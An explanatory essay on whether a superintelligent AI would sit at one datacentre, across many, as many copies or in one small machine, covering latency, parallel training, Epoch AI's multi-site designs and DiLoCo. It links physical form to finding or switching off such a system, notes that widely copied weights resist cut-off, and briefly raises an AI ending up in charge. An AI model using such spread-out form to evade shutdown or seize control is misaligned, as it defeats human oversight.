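# Would a superintelligent system be spread out or concentrated in one machine? Physical form, miniaturisation and control

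## What it means for an AI system to be in one place

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in practically all intellectual work. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. People have argued for decades about what such a system would do, but less about its physical form, including how many chips it would need, how many buildings they would occupy and how much power they would draw. The answer matters outside engineering because anyone who wanted to find such a system, or switch it off, would need to know what to look for.

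There are four main candidates:

- one large site: a single datacentre campus whose chips, tens of thousands of them or many more, work as one machine over fast local links;
- many datacentres: one system whose parts sit in different cities or countries, with long-distance fibre between them;
- many copies: thousands or millions of running instances of the same model, each able to work alone, which cooperate somewhat as the staff of a company does;
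- one small machine: a cabinet, a desktop computer or something smaller still that holds the whole system.

An AI system can be both concentrated and spread out. A developer could train a model at one enormous site and then run it as a million copies, some of them on small machines. So it helps to ask first what "the system" refers to, since its parts can be in different places.

### Weights, copies, training runs and tools

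A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored as a file, so they are wherever somebody has saved a copy. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has one trillion of these numbers, also called parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026), which reported the model's preview on 6 October 2026. Mistral put the file on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and anyone with enough disk space can now download it. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, counted this as an advantage in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, because it is much harder to cut off access to a model whose weights exist all over the internet. A company that keeps its weights secret still has a file to guard, but it has far fewer copies to keep track of.

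A model stored as a file on a disk produces no answers or actions until someone loads its weights into the memory of some chips and runs them, which is called inference. Each running instance is a copy, and at any given moment it is located on particular chips in a particular rack. Unlike the file, a copy also has a working memory of the text and results it has handled so far. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* specifies that this can be up to a million tokens (word fragments) for Large 4. If an operator shuts down a copy, the weights survive, but the working memory is lost unless it has been saved elsewhere. Copies can share the same chips, since operators routinely run many conversations at once through one loaded set of weights. Such copies differ only in their working memories. The chip maker NVIDIA advertises larger chip memory partly because it allows larger batches of these conversations.

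The training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights, and it happens at a particular time as well as in a particular place. Large 4's run took two months on about 4,000 NVIDIA chips in Mistral's own European datacentres, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. Once a run ends, the owner can use the chips for other work, and an inspector who visited a month later might find no trace of the model there. Training can also overlap with running. Mistral went on training Large 4 for three weeks after the preview opened, so customers were using one version while the company worked on the next. If a system never stopped learning, its training run would have no end date, and the place of training would matter for as long as the system existed.

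Finally, a system's sensors and tools can be far from its chips. In function calling, which Large 4 supports, the model outputs a request, separate software carries it out (a database search, say, or a command to a machine), and the result goes back into the copy's working memory. That software can be on another continent, and so can a camera that supplies the images. Whether these things count as parts of the system is partly a matter of definition.

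### Bandwidth and latency

Whether chips in different places form one machine depends mostly on the links between them. A link has two properties that are easily confused. Bandwidth is how much data it carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to arrive, however little data it carries. A courier who drives a thousand one-terabyte disks across town in an hour achieves a bandwidth of about 2.2 terabits per second, some 200 times that of a good office internet line, but the latency is an hour, far too long for a phone call.

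Large 4's weights take up about 1.05 terabytes in their official 8-bit form. Sending them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes most of a day. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, takes 10 gigabits per second as typical of a business line. At that rate, the transfer takes 14 minutes. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, enough to send the weights in about a twentieth of a second if nobody else were using it.

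A company can always spend money on more fibre to increase bandwidth, but spending does much less to reduce latency. Light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre and 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km, however many cables are laid. A person would barely notice a delay of 24 milliseconds, but one of NVIDIA's current chips can read through its entire memory one and a half times in that interval.

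The effect of the delay depends on how often the parts have to exchange data. A language model works through its layers in order, each taking the output of the one before. If a model had 60 layers and had to send its intermediate results over those 4,800 km after each one, travel alone would take almost a second and a half per token, which is too slow to be practical. If the parts exchange data only every five seconds, as in the training scheme that Epoch AI analyses, the same 24 milliseconds is negligible. Whether chips are "in one place" therefore depends on the job. They are when the time they spend exchanging data is short compared with the time they spend computing between exchanges. Chips spread across a continent can meet that condition for some kinds of training, but they fall far short of it when running a single copy of a model.

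### From the chip to the network

The table compares hardware at increasing scales, using the specifications NVIDIA publishes for its Vera Rubin generation, which is now in full production. The largest entry, Epoch AI's hypothetical network of datacentres in the eastern United States, assumes somewhat older chips.

| Step | Chips | Chip memory | Power | Bandwidth for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
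| Network of 23 sites | about 3.7 million | depends on the chip | 10 GW | 0.007 TB/s at best, to the next site |
| Site | 40,000 | 12,000 TB | 100 MW | 0.45 TB/s, to other racks |
| Rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 180–230 kW | 3 TB/s, to chips in the same rack |
| Server | 8 | 2.3 TB | about 20 kW | direct links between the chips |
| Chip | 1 | 288 GB | about 2.5 kW | 19.2 TB/s, to its own memory |

The power figures for the chip and the server are their shares of a 100 MW site's power, which is more than the silicon itself draws. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 1,400 watts for one chip of the previous generation, roughly what a hair dryer uses on a medium setting. NVIDIA's page gives no power figure for a whole Vera Rubin rack. Dividing up the site's power gives 180 kW per rack, and Hashrate Index, a trade publication, reports 190 to 230 kW depending on the operating mode. It also reports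 that a rack weighs about 4,000 pounds.

The rack is the most interesting step for the present question. It is a cabinet, one object that a forklift can move, and its 72 chips have such fast links that, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts it, they "behave as a single accelerator". This takes an extraordinary amount of wiring: Lockwood, in notes on the hardware, counts 5,000 copper cables in one such rack, two miles of them. The links are also what has improved lately. Between the last generation and this one, the memory in a rack barely moved (20 terabytes to 20.7), while the total bandwidth between its chips went from 130 to 216 terabytes per second. (Another NVIDIA document has 260 for the new rack.)

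A chip that can exchange 3 terabytes per second with other chips in its rack can exchange only 0.45 terabytes per second with everything outside it. NVIDIA sells racks in blocks of eight, and a site consists of many such blocks plus power and cooling. Companies are building sites far larger than the 100 MW in the table, and several plan to exceed a gigawatt, but a larger site does not by itself give each chip a faster connection outside its rack.

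Bandwidth per chip drops much more steeply between sites. Epoch AI's design calls for 6 petabits per second between neighbouring datacentres, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable, but many chips share that link. Even at the smallest of the 23 sites, with about 110,000 chips, each chip would get around 7 gigabytes per second to the next site, over 400 times less than a Rubin chip has inside its rack. The comparison mixes two generations of hardware, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is far too big for this to change the conclusion. Anyone who spreads one system over several sites has to reduce the amount of data its parts exchange.

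### A one-terabyte model

A real model can fit in a single server. Mistral's Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits per parameter its weights take up 1.05 terabytes. Four Rubin chips have 1.15 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights with about 100 gigabytes left for working memory. In practice operators want more room, and the examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight chips, or one server's worth, according to News.at. A single rack has enough memory for 19 full sets of the weights, and a 100 MW site could hold about 10,000 at four chips each.

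The requirement here depends far more on memory than on arithmetic. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it is divided into 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, of which only four, plus one that is always active, process any given token. Each step uses about 52 billion parameters, 5% of the total, but the rest must still be in memory because the choice of experts changes from one token to the next.

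Operators can also store each number less precisely. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives about 610 gigabytes for the official 4-bit version and 298 for the smallest version that outside programmers have made with the llama.cpp software. Staff at Hugging Face ran the model on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at around 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, written for a French Apple news site, says that no Mac can run the model, but this refers to the official version. The versions that fit on a Mac store numbers much less precisely, and as Lautier points out, nobody has published a measurement of how much this harms the model. One of them is only 233 gigabytes, small enough for the memory of a single Rubin chip, but it may not be as capable as the original.

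Training takes far more hardware: Spider's Web reports 3,800 chips for Mistral's Large 4, nearly a thousand times the four that could hold one copy. At 72 chips per rack, that makes 53 racks. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* gives 132 to 140 kW per rack for hardware of that generation, so the run would have drawn roughly 7 MW. That much equipment would fill a large room, well short of a full site. But Mistral is a fairly small developer, and the biggest ones fill whole sites. Google, for example, split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several neighbouring datacentre buildings.

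Large 4 is nowhere near superintelligence. Lautier ranks it fifth among models with public weights on a general index of ability. Nobody knows how many parameters a superintelligent system would need, or whether it would be this sort of model at all. But training a much larger model would still take far more hardware than running it. Epoch AI's 10 GW network of 23 datacentres is meant to train a hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters, about seventy times the size of Large 4, over some 100 days. At 8 bits per parameter, the finished weights would take up 72 terabytes and fit in four of today's Vera Rubin racks, though running the model at a useful speed for many users would take more.

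### Three senses of "distributed"

Much of the disagreement about whether superintelligence would be "distributed" comes from people using the word in different senses. It can describe location (the hardware is in many places), control (many parties own the systems and decide what they do), or identity (there are many agents instead of one, each with its own working memory and perhaps its own aims).

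Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) was concerned with control when it promised to put AI "in people's hands through distributed intelligence" by publishing weights in compressed formats. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, is also mainly about control. It recalls that hobbyists in the 1970s hoped small, cheap computers would take power away from the owners of mainframes, and observes that AI has been moving the other way, towards bigger systems "in ever larger data centers". It warns that the few parties able to afford such machines, or the AI itself, could end up in charge. Still, it argues that the size of the machines does not settle who controls them, and that people could choose to keep control dispersed even if the machines stay large. That seems logically right, since a thousand firms with separate accounts can rent computing in one building and one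 firm can own datacentres on five continents, but it is harder to say whether dispersed control would last.

Whether a system is one agent or many is also a separate question from where it is located. The same essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who described a future system as "a country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei's picture has a whole population of agents in one place, while Epoch AI's network is spread out but is for training a single model. The essay then asks whether the AI or the company that owns the datacentre would rule the country, a question about control that can't be answered by knowing where the agents are or how many there are.

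Counting the agents is not straightforward either. A million copies of one model start with identical weights and diverge only through what enters their working memories. They could be called a million agents, or one agent working in a million places. The two cases would have the same hardware but differ in how the copies behave, in particular whether they pursue the same ends and whether one copy carries on with a task when another stops.

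## The case for one large, tightly connected site

Training a large language model on a single chip would take thousands of years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, reports that training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations such as multiplications). Each of Meta's Nvidia H100 chips performed about 400 trillion of these per second in practice, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years, and the model would not have fit in its memory. Meta used up to 16,384 chips and finished in about two months. The engineering case for a single site rests on the data those chips had to exchange during training.

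### Splitting one training run over many chips

Training happens in steps. The chips run a batch of text through the model, layer by layer, and compare the model's predictions with the real text. Then they work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which show how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Finally, they adjust all the weights, and the next step starts from the new ones. For Llama 3, a batch was about 16 million tokens, and a step works out at roughly six seconds.

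The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Each group of chips has a full set of weights and processes its own part of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of the step, when they have to add up their gradients so that they all make the same change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that each group has to receive at least about two numbers for every parameter in the model. For Llama 3 that makes 810 billion numbers per step, however little text the group has processed. The groups need the total only once per step, though, and software can send much of the data while the chips compute.

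Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, so some chips hold the first few layers, others the next few, and so on. Each group of chips, or stage, passes on only the intermediate result for each token, which for Llama 3 was 16,384 numbers on the way forward and as many again on the way back. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would work at a time, so engineers split it into smaller pieces called microbatches. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule still leaves the chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, which is 48% with 16 stages and 16 microbatches, and 19% with 16 stages and 64 microbatches. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this idle time if the chips have memory to spare.

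Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. A layer consists mostly of matrices, large tables of weights by which the chips multiply the intermediate results. Each chip takes a slice of the matrix and gets a partial answer. The chips usually have to combine these answers before the next multiplication can begin, so they must exchange data after every one or two multiplications, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. In the training runs of 2024, a multiplication typically took between 1 and 10 milliseconds. Chips on opposite sides of a continent, with a delay of 24 milliseconds between them, would spend most of their time waiting.

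A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by putting different experts on different chips, but then tokens have to travel to the right chips and back in every layer. For very long texts, Meta split the text itself between chips as well.

Large runs combine several of these methods. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one method alone is not enough for models with a trillion parameters. This is mostly because the traffic from each method grows with the number of pieces it creates, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers. Three moderate splits therefore produce less traffic than one extreme split across the same number of chips. Meta split each matrix 8 ways, the stack of layers 16 ways and the batch 128 ways, which gives 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

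| Method | What it divides | When chips exchange data | Numbers each chip receives per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 ways | each matrix | after every one or two multiplications | about 59 billion |
| Pipeline, 16 ways | the stack of layers | whenever a microbatch changes station | about 0.5 billion |
| Data, 128 ways | the batch | once per step | about 6 billion |

The last column comes from applying Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to Llama 3's published dimensions. The formulas simplify the layers, so the figures are rough, but tensor parallelism clearly produces most of the traffic, about nine-tenths of it. The next multiplication has to wait for this traffic. Meta kept it inside single servers, where eight chips share direct links, and sent the pipeline and gradient traffic across the building. The chips reached 38 to 43% of their theoretical maximum speed this way, and going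 from 8,192 chips to 16,384 lowered the percentage by only two points.

Delays grow quickly outside the rack, even on one campus. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network on which Meta developed Llama 4. Latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone of a building than within a rack, 15 times higher between zones, and 30 times higher between buildings. Switches cause much of the added delay, and longer cables cause the rest. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs several buildings, so even the most tightly connected machines have much slower links between some chips than between others. Latency also affects a finished model. Better communication software cut the time Llama 4 Maverick took to generate text by 15 to 80%, depending on how Meta had spread the model over the hardware.

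Microsoft has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in the design of Fairwater, its family of AI datacentres, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the buildings have two storeys to pack the chips closer together. The second storey made the design harder, since engineers had to route the cables and coolant pipes differently and support the extra weight. Microsoft probably accepted this extra work because even a few dozen metres of cable make a difference.

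### How large one machine can usefully get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a tightly connected site can grow before making it larger stops helping. Measuring this would take millions of chips, so they built a mathematical model of a training run that has to finish within three months. They mainly considered dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and assumed that developers follow a 2022 rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For the simplest calculations, they assumed a batch of 4 million tokens, a model about 100 layers deep, and a minimum of 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the data exchange that goes with it. They also assumed that chips never break down, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

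The difficulty comes from having to finish training within three months. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much text, and so about a hundred times as much computation. Enlarging the batch of text used in each step hardly improves the gradients beyond a limit called the critical batch size, so a larger model needs more steps. To fit them all into three months, developers have to shorten each step by spreading it over more chips, which leaves each chip with less work per step.

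Splitting a computation into small pieces is inefficient because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data. Multiplying two square matrices with d numbers on a side takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 needs matrices of nearly 900 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units fully used. With much smaller matrices, those units sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. The links between chips impose a similar limit.

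Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers drop below 80% of the efficiency a single chip can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough to train a dense model of some 15 trillion parameters. Epoch AI put the largest run known at the time at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach the turning point around 2027. The turning point is slightly higher for the H100's predecessor, the A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its arithmetic is slower but its memory and links are not slower by as much.

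Beyond this point a bigger site still gets more done, but each chip does less. In a typical case, the work done per chip might fall with the fourth root of the number of chips, so sixteen times as many chips would do eight times as much work.

Latency sets a harder limit at larger scales. In each training step, the calculation must pass through all the layers and back, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. A model with 120 layers, the number Epoch AI uses, therefore needs 480 multiplications in a row. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, no matter how many chips share the work. About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time has a little under 400 trillion parameters, and its training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

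This ceiling falls with the square of the delay. If an operator spread the chips over 1,000 km and still had them exchange results after every multiplication, the delay would be at least 5 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, and the ceiling would drop to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest run known in 2024. An operator with two distant sites would instead split only the batch between them, so the long delay would come at the end of each step rather than hundreds of times within it.

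Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that these limits are very sensitive to small errors in the inputs, and that the latency estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. They calculated that the turning point would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if every chip in a cluster had the kind of fast link then found only inside a server, and to 5 × 10³¹ if latency also fell tenfold. Today's racks go part of the way, with fast links between 72 chips, so the original figure is probably too low for 2026.

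The larger uncertainty is batch size. One published rule for how fast batches can grow with the model would move the turning point to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Another, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would move it to 3 × 10³³, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that one rather optimistic. If batches can grow this much, chips can also work longer between exchanges, which makes it easier to spread training across several sites. Cost may also limit training before physics does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

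### Signal delay and the size of a mind

The limits so far apply to one method of training. A more general argument would apply to any mind on any hardware, because no signal travels faster than light. Sandberg (1999) made this argument in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, including planet-sized ones. He divided the length of a system by the distance a signal travels through it in one working cycle. If the ratio is small, information from any part reaches every other part well within a cycle. If it is large, the parts go through many cycles with out-of-date information about each other.

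The brain is about 0.1 metres long and its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross it. A neuron's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so the ratio of crossing time to cycle time is about 1. Sandberg calculated a ratio of between 0.001 and 0.01 for the processors of the time and about 3 for the internet.

If a mind thinks as one, meaning that all its parts must be up to date at every step, it can be no wider than the distance its signals travel in one step. Signals in fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a step of 10 milliseconds allows a width of about 2,000 km, roughly the distance from Madrid to Berlin. A mind a thousand times faster would have steps of 10 microseconds and could be 2 km across, the size of a datacentre campus. A mind a million times faster would have to fit into 2 metres, about the height of a rack. These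 limits assume one-way signals, and they halve if the parts need a reply within the same step.

Signal delay barely limits the size of a mind that runs at human speed. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculated that a similar mind using signals at the full speed of light could extend over 30,000 km, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays slowed it down. So the argument favours concentration only if the system is much faster than a person, or at least needs to coordinate its parts much faster.

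Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, applies the same reasoning to a community of minds. If people ran as software at a million times human speed and wanted to talk with no more than two seconds' delay by their own clocks, they would have to live within about 300 metres of each other. Henson puts them in the deep ocean, where plenty of cold water would carry off the heat, and estimates that up to 28 million could fit on a sphere of that diameter. His limit is 150 times the 2 metres above because he allows a two-second delay in conversation, rather than 10 milliseconds for a step (he also uses the speed of light in a vacuum).

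Henson cites high-frequency trading as an example. Firms moved into buildings near a network hub in Lower Manhattan because this put them 8 microseconds ahead of competitors on Wall Street, the delay of about 1.6 km of fibre. Firms further away could still trade, but they lost to those closer to the hub.

The size limit depends on how often the chips must exchange results, which can be much more often than the system produces an output. A language model that produces 100 tokens per second spends 10 milliseconds on each, long enough for a signal to travel 2,000 km through a cable. But if the chips share every one of its 100 layers, they have to exchange results at least 100 times in those 10 milliseconds, so they can be at most 20 km apart even if the arithmetic takes no time. For a step of 10 nanoseconds, cable length is not yet the obstacle, because one multiplication and exchange takes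 9 microseconds in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, 900 times too long.

### How much has to agree at every step

The argument's weak point, as Sandberg recognised, is the assumption that every part of a mind has to be up to date at every step. People react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in only when necessary. The conscious mind can lag by several hundred milliseconds and still experience itself as unified and in charge. Sandberg suggested that a mind with more such levels could be much larger without losing its unity. Its highest level would be slow, but most of its activity would not have to wait for that level.

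The Llama 3 run had a similar structure. About nine-tenths of the traffic stayed among the eight chips of a server. The traffic that crossed the building was mostly gradients, sent once every six seconds. A signal in fibre travels 1.2 million km in that time, so delay alone gave Meta little reason to keep all its groups of chips in one place. Bandwidth was a better reason, but low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, needs much less of it.

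The delay argument therefore supports a tightly connected core, which may be much smaller than a site. For Llama 3, the core was one server. A defender of the single site can reply that the core should grow with the system. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplest calculation, which considers only network traffic, the best number of chips per tensor-parallel group grows with the square root of the total, faster than for the other ways of dividing the work. By this calculation, a cluster a hundred times larger than Meta's, with 1.6 million chips, would work best with groups of about 80 chips instead of eight. That is only slightly more than one of today's racks holds. A core as large as a whole site would require either a far larger cluster or a strong reason to finish each step as fast as possible.

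Readers of Henson's article raised similar objections. One pointed out that a fast mind can work on a thousand other projects while it waits for a distant answer. Another, Tim Freeman, accepted that a well-organised community of fast minds might have to be small, but saw no reason why there should be only one. Communities could keep founding new ones, filling the universe with "squabbling fiefdoms". Speed would then limit the size of each agent but not the total amount of hardware, which fits poorly with the idea of one giant machine.

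### Do developers still need giant sites?

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who helped to run one of these machines, raises a different objection. He supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft before moving to VAST, a data-storage company. In May 2026 he published a short conference talk, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), which he describes as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorialising. In it, he argues that the industry built its largest clusters to solve a problem that has since gone away.

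Lockwood's main evidence is a comparison between two OpenAI models. After GPT-4 succeeded in 2023, Microsoft spent billions on a much larger machine to train a much larger successor. OpenAI released this model in February 2025, announced its retirement two months later and shut it down in July. (Lockwood doesn't name it, but the dates fit GPT-4.5.) It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. He infers from the price that a single copy needed about 120 chips, assuming that GPT-4o ran on one eight-chip server. Meanwhile OpenAI had trained its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This model was a great success, and Lockwood thinks it was trained on a smaller, older machine.

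He also describes how unpleasant the giant runs were. The chips, and the processors and network cards around them, were often among the first off the production line, so specialists had to watch the machine day and night and deal with error messages nobody had seen before. A run could also fail for good after several weeks, and all of that work would be lost.

Lockwood attributes the continued building of such machines mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4's success was recent, and the site was due for completion in 2026. Lockwood thinks these clusters are still useful but no longer essential.

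Defenders of large sites can fairly reply that the evidence about the reasoning model is indirect. Lockwood infers the smaller machine from the release dates, from Microsoft never mentioning a second giant cluster, and from OpenAI not releasing a video about how hard the training was. The estimate of 120 chips assumes similar profit margins on both models. One expensive model that customers didn't find worth the price can't show that larger models have stopped improving. It may only have been too expensive to run on the hardware of early 2025. If the 120 chips were H100s, they had 9.6 terabytes of memory in total, less than half of what a single Vera Rubin rack has now.

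Speed may be the best reply, and Lockwood himself offers it. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000, using about the same number of chip-hours. He looked at data from a couple of dozen production runs and found that developers seem to prefer runs of hours or days on models of moderate size. A short run needs fewer night shifts, and if it fails, the developer finds out sooner. Ten separate clusters could also complete ten runs in a month, but they would do them side by side, which doesn't work if each experiment depends on the result of the last. This might matter a great deal to a developer in a race or an AI system trying to improve itself.

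The speed-up also depends on the connections between chips. When Llama 3 was trained, each group of chips processed 16 sequences of text per step. With ten times as many groups and the same batch, each group would have had fewer than two sequences, and the chips would have spent far more time exchanging gradients or idle. A developer who wants the result in three days therefore needs either a larger batch or faster links. This is a better argument for a large, tightly connected site than the claim that bigger models are always better.

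Even if Lockwood is right, the alternative he describes is still fairly concentrated. His "moderately sized" clusters can have thousands of chips working in step over fast local links. He argues against building ever larger clusters, and doubts that anyone will be able to justify another generation of them. The next few years should test his argument. If companies begin even larger single clusters on land they had not bought before 2025, sunk cost will be a much less convincing explanation.

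## The case for one system spread over many datacentres

A company that wants a bigger machine than one place can power has to build in several. Epoch AI projects that, if present trends hold, training clusters will reach 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that accommodating five would "take some work". Utilities need more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 MW or more. A company can also generate its own electricity, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacentre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

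Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Utilities build the grid for the hours of highest demand, so many gas plants stand idle most of the time. One plant in Maryland, with about 800 MW to spare, produces 2% of what it could over a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 GW to new datacentres if the datacentres agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. That capacity is spread across the country, so a developer can use it for a single training run only if distant sites can work together.

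### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI's hypothetical network connects 23 gas plants between Illinois and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. It uses ordinary data parallelism, as Meta did between groups of chips in one building, so all the sites must add up their gradients before the next training step begins. The calculation is the same as on a single site, so the model should be just as good, and the main concern is how long the chips wait for the gradients to be added up.

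The run would process 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, about 70 times the size of Llama 3's. That makes 1.8 million steps, and each must take about 4.8 seconds or less for the run to finish in 100 days. The gradients for 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, total a little over a petabit. If the datacentres are connected in a ring, each link has to carry roughly that amount once in each direction. At 6 petabits per second this takes 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time adds 24 milliseconds. This exchange takes under 5% of a step, so even if the chips sat idle during it, the run would take at most five days longer than on one site.

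The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches. Epoch AI estimates that the datacentres would cost around $90 billion and the racks of chips $150 billion. Connecting the 23 sites into one machine would therefore account for less than 0.2% of the total cost.

The design depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million. If 63 million were the useful limit here too, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a pause of over 0.2 seconds per step would nearly double the length of the run. More fibre would shorten the pause until the racks' network ports reached capacity, but the pause could never be shorter than the 24 milliseconds of travel time.

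Epoch AI still expects companies to enlarge single sites first, and to turn to networks mainly for clusters above 10 GW. Long links add points of failure, and a network's developer needs permits in many places at once. A single site is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that a network can, plus methods that need constant data exchange and so don't work on a network. Crusoe, an American developer, says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

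### Training with fewer exchanges

Most owners of spare chips have no private fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if they used the same method over home connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took around 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per number, each exchange of gradients would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

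The usual remedy is to exchange less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method in 2023 under the name DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". A round of it works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps. Site i ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
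3. Each site calculates how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the sites average these differences to get Δ.
4. All sites go back to θ and make one shared change based on Δ, called the outer step. The result is the starting point for the next round.

If the outer step only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

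With H = 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Between exchanges, each site updates its own copy of the model and the copies drift apart, so the system is temporarily several related models instead of one. In the original experiments, this caused only a small loss of quality, even at 500 steps.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but all of it still arrives at once, while the chips wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments. The sites send one after every step, so they send each fragment once every 24 steps and receive the merged version two steps later. This keeps the network in constant use at a low rate, and the chips hardly ever stop.

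Developers can also shrink the messages through quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, which ruined the model. Developers can also make the updates sparse by sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, sends the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, making it 146 times smaller. The sites add whatever they didn't send to the next update, a technique called error feedback. This may be why 2 bits are enough for SparseLoCo but not for the method Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested.

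These savings multiply, so exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step, and at 4 bits instead of 32, would cut the traffic by a factor of 4,000. That would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one, and much of that time could overlap with computing. This is only a calculation, and nobody has shown that a model of this size would tolerate both changes at once over home connections. Still, savings on this scale are why slow links no longer rule out large training runs.

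### Splitting the model over slow links

Each site in a DiLoCo run needs enough memory for the whole model, which excludes most home computers. The company Pluralis Research has instead used pipeline parallelism over the internet, so that each machine holds only a few layers. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, explains why this seems too slow at first. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the intermediate result for a text of about 4,000 tokens is 67 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, a machine needs about five seconds to send it to the next. With 32 layers on 32 machines, one text would take nearly three minutes to go through the model in one direction, and training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes.

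Pluralis redesigned the model so that the intermediate results always lie in a small subspace, so a few numbers describe them exactly. This made the messages about 100 times smaller and cut the five seconds to 0.05. The company then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world, some with connections as slow as 80 megabits per second.

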